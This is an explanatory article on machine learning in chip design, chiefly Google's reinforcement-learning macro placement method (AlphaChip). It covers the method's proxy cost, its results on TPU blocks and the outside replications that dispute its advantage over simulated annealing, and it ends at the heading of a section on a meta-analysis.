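# AI-driven chip design and hardware automation

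## How a chip is designed and how the steps came to be automated

Electronic design automation, or EDA, is software that turns a description of a circuit into a layout that a factory can manufacture, and then checks that layout. AI-driven chip design uses machine learning for parts of this work. It includes neural networks that arrange a chip's components or predict its speed, language models that write hardware code, and agents, which are language models that operate design tools over many steps with little supervision. Chipmakers also use machine learning inside their factories. Much of the interest in the subject comes from accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI computation, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). If AI improved accelerators or got them to market sooner, AI developers would have more computing power to build the next AI.

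Engineers had automated most of the steps between a chip's description and its layout well before machine learning arrived, so the new methods have to beat conventional software that has been improved over decades. For example, a tutorial from OpenROAD, a project that develops open-source electronic design automation (EDA) software, takes a small processor core named ibex from code to finished layout. It uses the public design files of a 130-nanometre process node (a generation of manufacturing technology, named by a length). The run takes about eight minutes on a machine with eight processor cores, and most of the human work comes before it starts.

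### Specification, RTL and verification

A design starts with a specification of what the block must do, how fast it must run, and how much power and space it may use. Architects turn that into a broad structure. For ibex, this meant choosing which instructions to support and splitting the handling of each instruction into two stages, so that work on one instruction overlaps with work on the next. Designers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. This code describes the chip as registers, which hold values from one clock tick to the next, and the logic between them. People do both jobs, which typically take weeks or months for a new block and far longer for a whole processor. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) dates the start of Intel's 486 project to 1986, and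 the chip came out in 1989.

Engineers designed the first microprocessors without RTL. At Intel, they drew transistors with pencil and paper and checked small pieces with a circuit simulator, a program that solves the equations for voltages and currents. IBM had such a program in 1962, according to *SPICE developed*, by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. SPICE, the simulator that lasted, came from the University of California, Berkeley. Nagel, who wrote it, recalls in *The Origins of SPICE* that it was released to "friendly users" in the fall of 1971 and presented publicly in April 1973.

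Intel's circuit simulation could handle only a few hundred transistors, but the 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000. That year, engineers therefore wrote a FORTRAN program that reproduced the logic of a companion chip, the 8087, without modeling voltages. For the 80286, they wrote the register-transfer-level (RTL) model first and then translated it into transistor drawings by hand. A strict clocking scheme made this possible because it let one group of engineers check that the logic gave the right value at each clock tick while another checked that the signals arrived before the tick. Chip designers still check logic and timing separately.

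Verification checks that the RTL computes the values the specification calls for. It produces a list of bugs and, eventually, a design that the team trusts. Engineers write tests and run them in a simulator until they reach coverage closure, when the tests have exercised every behaviour on an agreed list. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts verification at 60 to 70% of the development cycle in many projects. At Intel, RTL simulation used more than 80% of the computing resources. Some verification needs no tests. For the Pentium, Intel's engineers built an equivalence checker, which proves mathematically that two versions of a circuit compute the same function. But an equivalence checker needs a trusted version to compare against, and there usually isn't one for the RTL because the specification is written in prose.

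### Logic synthesis

Logic synthesis translates RTL into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections, or nets, between them. The components are mostly standard cells, small ready-made gates from a library that the factory supplies. Besides the RTL and the library, the synthesis software needs timing constraints. For ibex, the only one is a clock period of 17.4 nanoseconds, or about 57 million ticks a second.

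*AutoEDA* (2025) describes the three stages in which the software works. The software first converts the RTL into a simple intermediate form, such as a network made only of AND gates and inverters. It then restructures that network so that signals pass through fewer gates, and finally covers the network with cells from the library. Synthesis takes hours for a large block, but OpenROAD's log shows that it took two seconds for a toy circuit that computes greatest common divisors.

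Intel's engineers quickly handed this step over to software. On the 386, they used Berkeley programs to simplify the logic and a cell library to build it. For the 486, they assembled a system that went from RTL to layout with no hand-drawn schematics. They applied it only to the control logic and still laid out the arithmetic circuits by hand. Agreeing on a shared cell library was one of the more political assignments in the company because every project group wanted its own cells.

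Commercial tools arrived at about the same time. Verilog dates from 1985, and Synopsys was funded in 1987 on the basis of automatic synthesis, according to slides by Sangiovanni Vincentelli, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the company. Synopsys and its rival Cadence are still the largest EDA vendors.

### Floorplanning and placement

Floorplanning sets the block's outline, its power grid, and the positions of its external pins and any macros, which are large fixed blocks such as memories. The block in the ibex tutorial is a rectangle of 798 by 800 micrometres with no macros. An accelerator block can have hundreds of macros, and engineers have traditionally arranged them by hand or corrected a layout generated by software.

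Placement then gives every standard cell a position. What the placer wants is short wires, because long ones are slow and use power, but the wires do not exist yet. So it estimates each net's length by drawing the smallest box around the net's pins and adding the box's width to its height. This is the half-perimeter wirelength, or HPWL:

HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

A net with pins at (10, 20), (40, 60) and (70, 30), in micrometres, has a box 70 − 10 = 60 wide and 60 − 20 = 40 high, so its HPWL is 100 micrometres. For three pins, this estimate equals the length of the shortest wiring in horizontal and vertical segments. With more pins, it can be too low. Four pins at the corners of the same box also have an HPWL of 100 micrometres but need at least 140 micrometres of wire. A placer sums HPWL over all nets, which takes a fraction of a second even for a big circuit.

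Minimising that sum is hard because there are far too many possible arrangements to try them all. From the 1960s, programs divided the netlist into parts with few connections between them, assigned each part a region of the chip, and repeated this within each region. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983) proposed a simpler method in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, modelled on the slow cooling that lets a metal settle into a good crystal. The program starts from any arrangement and repeatedly tries swapping two components. It keeps any swap that lowers the sum, and it keeps a swap that raises the sum by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is a number that plays the part of temperature. If a swap raises the sum by 10, the probability is about 90% at T = 100 and about 1 in 22,000 at T = 1. The program begins with a high T and lowers it in small stages, so early on it can escape a poor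 arrangement that no single swap would improve, and towards the end it accepts almost only improvements.

The IBM team tried this on the arrangement of 98 chips on one carrier in a mainframe computer, a problem similar to placing components on a single chip. After 250,000 attempted swaps and 12 minutes of computing, the estimated wire length was about 10% lower than in the original arrangement, and the worst congestion was about 30% lower. Intel's engineers used an annealing program called TimberWolf on the 386. Gelsinger and colleagues write that the idea "seemed rather chaotic at best" but that the results were good.

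Annealing works well up to roughly 100,000 movable components and then becomes too slow, according to the history of placement in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. It dominated until the mid-1990s, improved partitioning methods led for about ten years, and in the 2000s analytical placers overtook both on the large public test circuits. An analytical placer moves all the cells at once. It treats their coordinates as continuous numbers and minimises

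W(x) + λ·D(x)

where W is a smooth approximation of total HPWL, D is a penalty for crowding, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without D, the cells would collapse into a heap. Because both terms are smooth, calculus gives the direction in which each cell should move to lower the total. The program takes a small step in that direction, recomputes, and raises λ as it goes, until the cells have spread out. A last pass snaps them into legal rows. An early version of the idea, from the 1980s, modelled nets as springs and looked for the point where the forces balance. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a Google preprint, puts the revival down partly to better algorithms and partly to circuits of 10 to 100 million components, in which a single cell is so small that a placer can treat it as a point.

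None of this involves learning from earlier chips. DREAMPlace, a modern placer, runs on GPUs and uses tools developed for training neural networks, but it starts from scratch on every circuit.

### Clock tree, routing and sign-off

The clock signal has to reach every register at nearly the same moment. Clock tree synthesis adds a branching network of buffers (small amplifiers) to the placed cells to deliver it. This step took eight seconds for the toy circuit. In ibex, the signal still takes 1.41 nanoseconds to travel from its source to one register and 5.97 nanoseconds to another, and the timing analysis has to account for the difference.

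Routing draws the wires. A global router divides the chip into a coarse grid and decides which squares each net will cross, without overfilling any of them. A detailed router then assigns every wire a specific track and metal layer, following the factory's rules on widths and spacings. In one exercise in OpenROAD's tutorial, an earlier mistake has left two buffers at the same coordinates. The router reports seven rule violations, and moving one buffer clears them all. Programs took over much of this work in the 1980s too. Intel routed the 386 and 486 with software that drew on Berkeley algorithms.

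Once the wires are in place, the design goes through a set of final checks called sign-off. One program extracts the resistance and capacitance of every wire, and another uses those values to recompute the timing. Others check that the layout obeys the manufacturing rules and still matches the netlist. The software also fills empty areas with unconnected metal so that the wafer polishes flat. The output is a GDSII file, which describes the geometry of every layer. Sending it to the factory is called tape-out.

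Many later results depend on timing. The slack of a signal path is the time by which its signal must arrive minus the time at which it does arrive. In one OpenROAD exercise, five buffers connect two registers, and the clock ticks every 0.3 nanoseconds. The signal must reach the second register 0.155 nanoseconds before the next tick, which is at 0.145 nanoseconds, but it arrives at 1.809 nanoseconds. The slack is therefore 0.145 − 1.809 = −1.664 nanoseconds. The repair program enlarges gates and adds buffers, but the signal still arrives too late. With a slower clock that ticks every 0.9 nanoseconds, the repaired path meets its deadline with 0.019 nanoseconds to spare.

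Worst negative slack (WNS) is the slack of the slowest path, and total negative slack (TNS) adds up the shortfall of the worst late path at each endpoint. The tutorial's ibex layout has a WNS of −0.99 nanoseconds and a TNS of −1.29 nanoseconds, so one path accounts for most of the total shortfall. The layout misses its target slightly and would need a clock period of about 18.4 nanoseconds instead of 17.4. Its cells draw 32.5 milliwatts and cover 191,262 square micrometres. Power, performance (here, timing) and area, together called PPA, are the usual measures of a finished layout.

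In the 1980s, Intel began using programs that compute slack without simulating the circuit, after other manufacturers licensed to make its 286 chip embarrassed it by finding ways to run the chip faster than Intel did. Intel's engineers had been finding most slow paths on the finished 286, by stretching individual clock pulses until a failure disappeared.

Software does nearly all the work in these steps, but on a difficult chip engineers still choose hundreds of settings, read the logs, and go back to the floorplan when the routing fails. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) therefore describes industrial practice as still heavily dependent on experienced people. OpenROAD aims to take a design from RTL to GDSII in 24 hours without human involvement. The project reports more than 600 tape-outs, on processes no more advanced than 12 nanometres.

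### Masks and the Mead and Conway rules

The factory uses the GDSII file to make masks, the patterned plates through which it prints each layer onto silicon. Around 1970, people still cut these patterns by hand in a red film called rubylith. Dedicated computer systems from Calma and Applicon then let them store and edit the shapes in a database, according to Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity*.

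Layout remained a craft for people who knew a particular factory's process, because each process had its own rules on minimum widths and gaps. Early in 1977, Lynn Conway, a computer scientist at Xerox, asked what the simplest possible set of rules would be. Her answer, in a memoir passage reproduced in *VLSI design movement* (2024), was to write them as multiples of one basic length, lambda. A wire that must be three lambda wide is six micrometres wide in a process where lambda is two micrometres, and three micrometres wide when lambda shrinks to one, with no change to the layout.

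Conway and Carver Mead published the method as a textbook in 1979. Cadence credits the book with separating design from manufacturing, since a designer no longer had to understand the factory. In a trial that autumn, students and staff at 12 universities sent in 82 projects, and packaged chips came back 29 days after the deadline, including the time to make the masks and fabricate the chips, according to *VLSI Timeline*. Today's leading processes have many more layers and take months. Their design rules are also far longer and do not scale by a single length, but design is still separate from manufacturing, and companies such as Nvidia design chips without owning a factory.

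### Why optimisers work from estimates

PPA depends on the wires, whose exact layout is known only after detailed routing. That step determines which wires take detours and which run side by side and disturb each other, and therefore which paths are slow. In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) made 20 placements of each of ten circuits, which had 33,000 to 427,000 cells, and ran every placement through OpenROAD's whole flow. Each took 3.7 hours on average. At that rate, scoring the IBM team's 250,000 swaps would have taken about 105 years instead of 12 minutes. A full run on a larger commercial chip can take days.

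An optimiser therefore needs a faster substitute, but the fast ones predict timing poorly. Chen and Han compared how each estimate ranked the placements with their ranking by final WNS, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. HPWL, which takes seconds, scored −0.03. Timing analysis scored 0.38 after the clock tree, at about 8 minutes, and 0.86 after global routing, at 12 minutes. All the placements came from one competent program with different settings, so they probably differed less than a good placement differs from a bad one, and HPWL may be better at telling good from bad. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) found that HPWL tracks real wire length closely but is also only weakly related to timing, area and power. The weak relation to timing is not so surprising, because HPWL counts every net equally, whether its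 signal has time to spare or is already late.

This difficulty remains with machine learning. A learning system that needs thousands of scored attempts depends even more than annealing does on a score that is quick to compute. Google's placement method, for instance, optimises a proxy cost that combines wirelength, density and congestion. Some researchers instead train a network to predict the final timing, but the prediction is still an estimate.

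The table lists the conventional method for each step alongside the kinds of AI that researchers and vendors now try on it. It draws mainly on surveys by Zang and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Reinforcement learning, which appears several times, means learning by trial and reward.

| Step | Conventional method | AI now tried |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers, with simulators | Agents that propose a structure; learned search over accelerator designs |
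| RTL code | Engineers | Language models that write code and repair it from error messages |
| Verification | Engineers write tests; software runs them and proves equivalence | Language models that write tests and formal properties, and trace failures |
| Logic synthesis | Software since the 1980s | Neural networks that read the circuit as a graph; learned rewriting of logic |
| Floorplanning and placement | Software since the 1980s; engineers arrange or adjust macros | Reinforcement learning; image-generation methods; automatic tuning of conventional placers |
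| Power grid | Software, with engineers' settings | Neural networks that choose grid patterns and predict voltage drops |
| Clock tree | Software | Reinforcement learning that chooses the tool's settings |
| Routing | Software since the 1980s | Neural networks that predict congestion and rule violations |
| Sign-off | Software finds faults; engineers and software fix them | Neural networks that predict timing; agents that write and debug rule checks |
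| Mask-making | Software and factory equipment | Neural networks that predict how a pattern will print |
| The flow as a whole | Engineers' scripts | Reinforcement learning that tunes settings; agents that operate the tools |

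## Google's reinforcement-learning placement method and its authors' evidence

Macros are the hard part of placement because a macro can cover a sizeable piece of a block, whereas an analytical placer can treat standard cells as points. In 2020, engineers at Google still spent weeks or months arranging the macros of each new block. That year, a team at the company posted *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which used a neural network to arrange them. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) gave the full account in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*. They claimed that the method produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers in under six hours. Google released code for the method as Circuit Training in 2022 and named the method AlphaChip in 2024.

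### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, that observes a state and picks an action at each step. The agent learns from a number called the reward, which often arrives only after many steps, rather than from examples labeled with the right action. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's rule for choosing actions, called its policy, to make actions that led to high rewards more likely.

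In Google's method, the policy is a neural network. The state is the netlist and the positions of the macros placed so far, and an action puts the next macro on one square of a grid. An episode is one complete placement. The reward is zero for every action except the last, when it is the negative of the proxy cost.

The team compares placement to a board game in which the pieces, the board and the winning conditions change with every chip. There are more than 10^2500 ways to put 1,000 clusters on 1,000 squares, while Go has about 10^360 positions.

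A policy network stores what it has learned in its weights and can start the next circuit from there, while simulated annealing keeps nothing from one run to the next. The case for using reinforcement learning here depends largely on how much that earlier learning helps with later circuits.

### How the method places a block

The input is a netlist from a commercial synthesis tool, with up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. A partitioning program called hMETIS first groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters, keeping closely connected cells together. The method then divides the canvas into a grid of at most 128 by 128 squares, though the grids in the team's experiments had about 30 rows and 30 columns on average.

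Next, the software turns the clustered netlist into a graph whose nodes are macros and clusters. The strength of the link between two nodes depends on how many registers a signal passes through on the way from one to the other. It is 1 for a direct connection and halves with each register, and beyond four registers there is no link. Each node starts with a description of its type, width, height and position, which a small network converts into a list of 32 numbers, v. The graph network then repeats two updates:

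e_ij = f(v_i, v_j, w_ij)

v_i = average of e_ij over all neighbours j

Here e_ij describes the link between nodes i and j, w_ij is a weight for that link, and f is a small neural network that the nodes share. After one round, a node's numbers reflect its neighbours, and after two rounds they also reflect its neighbours' neighbours. Mirhoseini and colleagues call this an edge-based graph network because the learned step, f, acts on the links. They noticed that the trained policy tends to put macros on the same data path close together. They suggest that such macros end up with similar numbers and so get similar positions.

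The agent places the macros one at a time, largest first, because a large macro might not fit later. For each macro, the policy network gives every square a probability. A mask rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or make any square more than 60% full, and the program picks one of the remaining squares at random, weighted by these probabilities.

Once the agent has placed all the macros, a force-directed method places the clusters. It moves them in small steps, pulling connected nodes together as if each net were a spring and pushing overlapping nodes apart. The program then computes the proxy cost and gives the agent its reward.

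After a batch of placements, a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation updates the policy. For each action it computes an advantage A, roughly how much better the result was than a second network (the value network) had predicted. It also computes a ratio ρ, the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's. It then maximises the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

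where clip holds ρ within ε of 1. Suppose the old policy gave a square a 10% chance, the placement turned out better than predicted, and ε is 0.2. The formula favours raising that chance to 12% but gives no credit for going further, so one lucky placement cannot change the policy much.

The method outputs only macro positions. Engineers snap the macros to the power grid, fix them there, and let a commercial tool place the individual standard cells from scratch. The clusters and springs are used to score the agent's placements quickly.

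### The proxy cost

By the team's estimate, the policy needs tens of thousands of examples to learn from, and a commercial tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one placement, hence the proxy cost. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a study from the University of California, San Diego, give the most explicit account of the formula. They had to reconstruct it, since Google had released that part of the code only in compiled form:

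proxy cost = wirelength + γ·density + λ·congestion

Wirelength is the average HPWL of the nets, divided by the sum of the canvas's width and height. Density is the average fullness of the fullest 10% of squares. For congestion, the program roughly routes every net, mostly with L-shaped paths, and calculates the share of each square's wiring capacity that the nets and macros would use. It then averages the worst 5% of the values (10% in the *Nature* paper).

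Mirhoseini and colleagues weighted density and congestion at 0.01 each, but the public code's defaults were 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion. Google engineers advised the San Diego group to use 0.5 for both, and later public evaluations did so.

The choice can reverse the ranking of two placements. In an invented example, a canvas of 100 by 100 micrometres has four nets and two possible placements, one tightly packed and the other spread out. In the packed placement, the nets have HPWLs of 20, 30, 30 and 40 micrometres, which average 30, so the wirelength term is 30 / (100 + 100) = 0.15. In the spread-out placement, they are 40, 50, 50 and 60 micrometres, which average 50, so the term is 0.25.

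| | Packed | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Density | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Congestion | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Proxy cost with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.95 | 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.75 |
| Proxy cost with the *Nature* weights, 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.15 + 0.006 + 0.010 = 0.166 | 0.25 + 0.004 + 0.006 = 0.260 |

With weights of 0.5 the spread-out placement wins, and with the paper's weights the packed one does.

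Real placements have similar proportions. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) lists a placement of Ariane, a public processor core with 133 macros, with a wirelength of 0.102, a density of 0.518 and a congestion of 0.973. With weights of 0.5, its proxy cost is 0.848, and wirelength makes up 12% of the total. With the weights in *Nature*, the proxy cost would be 0.117, and wirelength would make up 87%. So if both groups measured the components on the same scale, the agent in the *Nature* paper was mainly minimising wirelength, while the 60% cap limited crowding. The Google team also tried several congestion weights on one TPU block and found that 0.1 gave the best balance, with less congestion and better timing but slightly longer wires.

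### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Pre-training means training the policy on earlier blocks before applying it to a new one. The team first trained the graph network alone, using 10,000 placements, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks. To get placements ranging from poor to good, the team saved the output of an ordinary policy at many points during its training. The graph network learned to predict each placement's wirelength and congestion. The team then removed the prediction layer and used the rest as the front end of the policy network.

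The team then trained the policy with reinforcement learning on 20 TPU blocks, which took 48 hours on 20 workers, each with one GPU and ten CPUs. The trained policy can place an unseen block in under a second. For better results, the team fine-tuned it by continuing the training on the new block alone. Fine-tuning took at most six hours on 16 workers, and a run ended early if two hours passed without an improvement of 0.5%.

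The "under six hours" in the paper's abstract covers only the fine-tuning. The months it gives for human engineers cover many rounds of placing a block, waiting for the commercial tool to evaluate the placement and trying again, sometimes after changes to the RTL. The two figures therefore measure somewhat different things, although even several six-hour runs with an evaluation after each would take weeks at most.

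Several experiments in the *Nature* paper support pre-training. Across four TPU blocks and Ariane, a policy trained from scratch for 24 hours did worse than a pre-trained one fine-tuned for 12. Results on an unseen block improved as the pre-training set grew from two blocks to five to 20. With only two, the policy soon overfitted, and its placements of the unseen block got worse as training went on. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a reply to the method's critics, reports that on Ariane a policy with no pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained one reached in six.

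Pre-training took 48 hours, more than the 42 hours that fine-tuning saved on a single block, so it saves time only when the model is reused across blocks. A TPU has dozens of them. If the run from scratch also used 16 workers, fine-tuning saved 42 × 16 = 672 worker-hours per block. Pre-training took 20 × 48 = 960 worker-hours, so the savings would exceed it by the second block.

However, these experiments measured proxy cost, and Cheng and colleagues point out that the *Nature* paper shows no benefit from pre-training in final timing, power or area. They also quote January 2022 notes to the public code, in which Google described results from scratch on Ariane as comparable to or better than the paper's fine-tuned ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-training is needed for quality, though the claim that it saves time is better supported.

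### Results on five TPU blocks

The paper's main table compares three sets of macro positions for five TPU blocks that were not in the pre-training set. The positions come from the fine-tuned policy, the engineers who had designed the previous TPU, and RePlAce, an open-source analytical placer that models components as electric charges repelling one another. In each case, a commercial tool placed the standard cells and performed global routing. WNS and TNS appear as positive shortfalls, so lower is better in every column.

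| Block | Method | WNS (ps) | TNS (ns) | Area (mm²) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) | Horizontal congestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RePlAce | 374 | 233.7 | 1.693 | 3.70 | 52.14 | 1.82 |
| 1 | Engineers | 136 | 47.6 | 1.681 | 3.74 | 51.12 | 0.13 |
| 1 | Google's method | 84 | 23.3 | 1.682 | 3.59 | 51.29 | 0.34 |
| 2 | RePlAce | 97 | 6.6 | 0.786 | 3.52 | 61.07 | 1.58 |
| 2 | Engineers | 75 | 98.1 | 0.830 | 3.56 | 62.92 | 0.23 |
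| 2 | Google's method | 59 | 170.0 | 0.695 | 3.13 | 59.11 | 0.45 |
| 3 | RePlAce | 193 | 3.9 | 0.867 | 1.36 | 18.84 | 0.19 |
| 3 | Engineers | 18 | 0.2 | 0.870 | 1.42 | 20.74 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Google's method | 11 | 2.2 | 0.868 | 1.38 | 20.80 | 0.04 |
| 4 | RePlAce | 58 | 11.2 | 0.944 | 2.21 | 27.37 | 0.03 |
| 4 | Engineers | 58 | 17.9 | 0.948 | 2.17 | 29.16 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Google's method | 52 | 0.7 | 0.943 | 2.21 | 28.50 | 0.03 |
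| 5 | RePlAce | 156 | 254.6 | 1.477 | 3.24 | 31.83 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Engineers | 107 | 97.2 | 1.481 | 3.23 | 37.99 | 0.00 |
| 5 | Google's method | 68 | 141.0 | 1.472 | 3.28 | 36.59 | 0.01 |

Google's method had better WNS than the engineers on all five blocks, its clearest advantage, but worse TNS on three. It used 16% less area and 12% less power on block 2, but on the other four blocks the areas differed by less than 1% and the power by 4% or less. Its wires were about 2% shorter on average. The abstract's phrase "superior or comparable" fits these results if "comparable" is read generously, since a TNS of 170 against the engineers' 98 is a large gap.

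RePlAce produced shorter wires than Google's method on three blocks, by as much as 13% on block 5, and ran in under an hour on one CPU. But its placements for blocks 1, 2 and 3 were unusable by the team's criteria. The team counts a placement as unusable if its worst negative slack (WNS) is well above 150 picoseconds or its congestion is over 1%, because later steps cannot repair that much. The team mostly used RePlAce's default settings and did not turn on its timing-driven mode, so an expert user might have got better results.

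The comparison with the engineers is also imperfect because the Google team ran its own method and RePlAce but took the engineers' numbers from the TPU group, which may have used a slightly different version of the commercial tool. Five blocks is also a small sample.

The team also tested simulated annealing on the same five blocks. They ran 80 annealing searches with different settings for 18 hours and kept the best. The resulting placements averaged 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than those from the team's own method, as measured by the proxy. According to the paper, which counts one GPU as ten CPUs, annealing took 2,880 CPU-hours and the team's method took 1,920. The latter figure excludes pre-training, which by the same conversion took 20 × 20 × 48 = 19,200 CPU-hours. Other researchers later built stronger versions of annealing, and much of the dispute over Google's method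 is about how it compares with them.

### The blind study of May 2020

Goldie and colleagues also describe an internal study, done before the *Nature* paper, that compared their method with human experts and the latest versions of two leading commercial placers on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the anonymous placements by their final metrics. A panel of seven physical design experts then reviewed the rankings before the organisers revealed which method had produced each placement. Google's method beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. It also came first more often than the human experts did.

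If the methods had been equally good, a split as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur by chance about one time in 20, and one as uneven as 15 to 1 about one time in 2,000. This comparison is the stronger of the two because it covers four times as many blocks as the *Nature* table and the judges did not know the source of each layout. An engineer who had worked on a block might still have recognised a familiar layout from its numbers, though the panel's review should have limited the effect.

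The larger problem is that nobody outside Google can check the study. The blocks are confidential, and Goldie and colleagues say the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons, so the study doesn't name the placers or publish the metrics. It also covers commercial software as it was in early 2020, and the vendors have released new versions since.

### Use in Google's chips and at MediaTek

The *Nature* paper reported that layouts from the method were used in the tape-out of a then-recent TPU. For that chip, a simulated-annealing pass adjusted the policy's macro placements, mainly by flipping macros, which the policy could not do, and shortened the wires by about 1%. The whole run took eight hours on average. Google later replaced the annealing with a simpler procedure that takes a few minutes. An outside firm did the clock tree and the detailed routing.

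Goldie and colleagues give counts for the chips that followed:

| Chip | Date | Layouts from the method |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | Taped out August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | Taped out September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium (sixth-generation TPU) | Taped out October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion (general-purpose data-centre processor) | Adopted March 2024 | 7 |

They add that the share of blocks and the margin over human experts both grew with each TPU generation. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) measures that margin as the reduction in average wirelength compared with the TPU group's own placements. These chips are no longer Google's newest. In November 2026, Vahdat announced additions to the eighth generation in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*.

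Production use is good evidence that the layouts work. A TPU programme costs billions of dollars, and a poor layout would make every chip slower or increase its power use. Goldie and colleagues write that it took a long time to win the TPU group's trust, even after the method was ahead on the metrics. A team that cautious is unlikely to have accepted 25 inferior layouts to make a research paper look good.

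But the counts cover only layouts that the TPU group accepted, with no figure for those it rejected. They also reflect a choice between this method and the alternatives the group had available, so they don't show whether another placer, or annealing with more compute, would have done as well on the same blocks.

MediaTek, a large designer of phone chips, is a more independent source because it had no stake in the original paper. In September 2024, a senior vice president announced that the company had extended AlphaChip to speed up development of its most advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* lists the Dimensity 5G line as one use. Google DeepMind published MediaTek's statement, which mentions combining the technique with "the industry's best practices" but gives no measurements, so readers can't tell how much of any gain came from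 Google's technique.

### The addendum and the released checkpoint

In September 2024, *Nature* published an addendum by the paper's authors with more detail on the method. According to *AlphaChip (controversy)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, the addendum stated that the study had used coordinate data from commercial design software, which the original paper had not disclosed. The data came from the synthesis step, in which modern tools give every cell a rough position. Google's software used these positions to even out the sizes of the standard-cell clusters before the agent started.

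The disclosure matters because some of the credit might belong to the commercial tool. Goldie and colleagues reply that the agent never receives the initial positions, and they report a test without them on one block of the sixth-generation TPU. They skipped the evening-out step and told hMETIS to make more balanced clusters instead. Wirelength fell by 0.8%, TNS got about 5% worse, and the other metrics barely changed. They have since dropped the step from production. The initial positions made little difference on that block, but one block is weak evidence about others, and the San Diego group found a large effect in a different experiment on Ariane.

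Along with the addendum, Google released a checkpoint, a file containing the weights of a pre-trained policy. The Decoder reports that Google trained it on 20 TPU blocks and that the researchers recommend pre-training on one's own blocks instead. Goldie and colleagues also say that a second team at Google reproduced the *Nature* results, first with the original code and then with its own reimplementation, which became the public version. This reproduction is a useful check against programming errors, but both teams worked for Google. Outsiders can fine-tune the checkpoint and measure the result on public designs, but they cannot repeat its training because the 20 blocks are still private.

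## Independent replications of AlphaChip and the dispute over them

Google's TPU blocks are confidential, so outside researchers have had to test AlphaChip on other circuits. Three evaluations have included new experiments: one by a second group at Google in 2022, and two by a group at the University of California, San Diego, in 2023 and 2025. In all three, simulated annealing beat Google's method in most comparisons. The AlphaChip team considers the first two evaluations badly flawed, and the San Diego group designed the third largely to answer their criticisms.

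### The "Stronger Baselines" draft

The 2022 evaluation is an unpublished manuscript, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, by Bae, Chatterjee and other researchers, most of them at Google. They had access to Google's internal code and tested the method on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public IBM circuits. Much of what is publicly known about this evaluation comes from *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, an article by Igor Markov, a former University of Michigan professor.

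The team thought that the *Nature* paper had compared its method with a weak version of annealing, which could swap two macros, shift one or mirror one. The team added two more changes, "move" and "shuffle". They also started from a sensible arrangement, with the macros in a spiral around the edge or packed from one corner, and gave both methods equal computing time. Annealing then usually reached a better proxy cost than reinforcement learning, and reached it sooner. Pre-training made little difference to the comparison.

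On the IBM circuits, Google's method also did worse than the analytical placer RePlAce, by roughly 20% in HPWL. On one circuit, its HPWL was 44.1, 60% higher than RePlAce's 27.5. Markov blames the coarse grid on which the method places macros, because it pushes small macros apart and lengthens the wires between them. The draft used RePlAce on individual cells, as its developers intended, whereas the *Nature* team had run it on clusters of cells.

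Google declined to publish the draft. A review committee at the company concluded that its claims "are not scientifically backed by the experiments", according to a court filing that Goldie and colleagues quote. They add that they gave the committee short scripts that used reinforcement learning to beat the draft's version of annealing. Neither side has released the TPU blocks, so outsiders can't settle who was right about them, but they can check the IBM results, and the San Diego group got similar ones.

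### The San Diego study of 2023

Andrew Kahng, who led the San Diego work with Chung-Kuan Cheng, had peer-reviewed the *Nature* paper and written an admiring commentary to accompany it. He also co-authored RePlAce, so he had some stake in both sides. After Google released its code in January 2022, his group spent about a year getting it to run on public designs, with help from Google engineers. The group had to reconstruct the force-directed placer and the proxy cost.

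In March 2023, Cheng and colleagues presented the results of tests on three public designs at 45 and 12 nanometres: Ariane, the four-core BlackParrot processor, and MemPool Group, a block with 324 macros. Communications of the ACM (2023) reported that human experts and annealing produced better layouts than Google's method in most cases. Google's code took 32 hours, compared with 12.5 hours for annealing and three minutes for a commercial placer from Cadence, according to runtimes that Markov took from the study for Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*.

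Patrick Madden of Binghamton University has compared different placers' wirelengths for decades. Using the San Diego group's results, he calculated that, relative to RePlAce, Google's method needed 35% more wire across 18 circuits and annealing needed 17% more.

### Markov's meta-analysis

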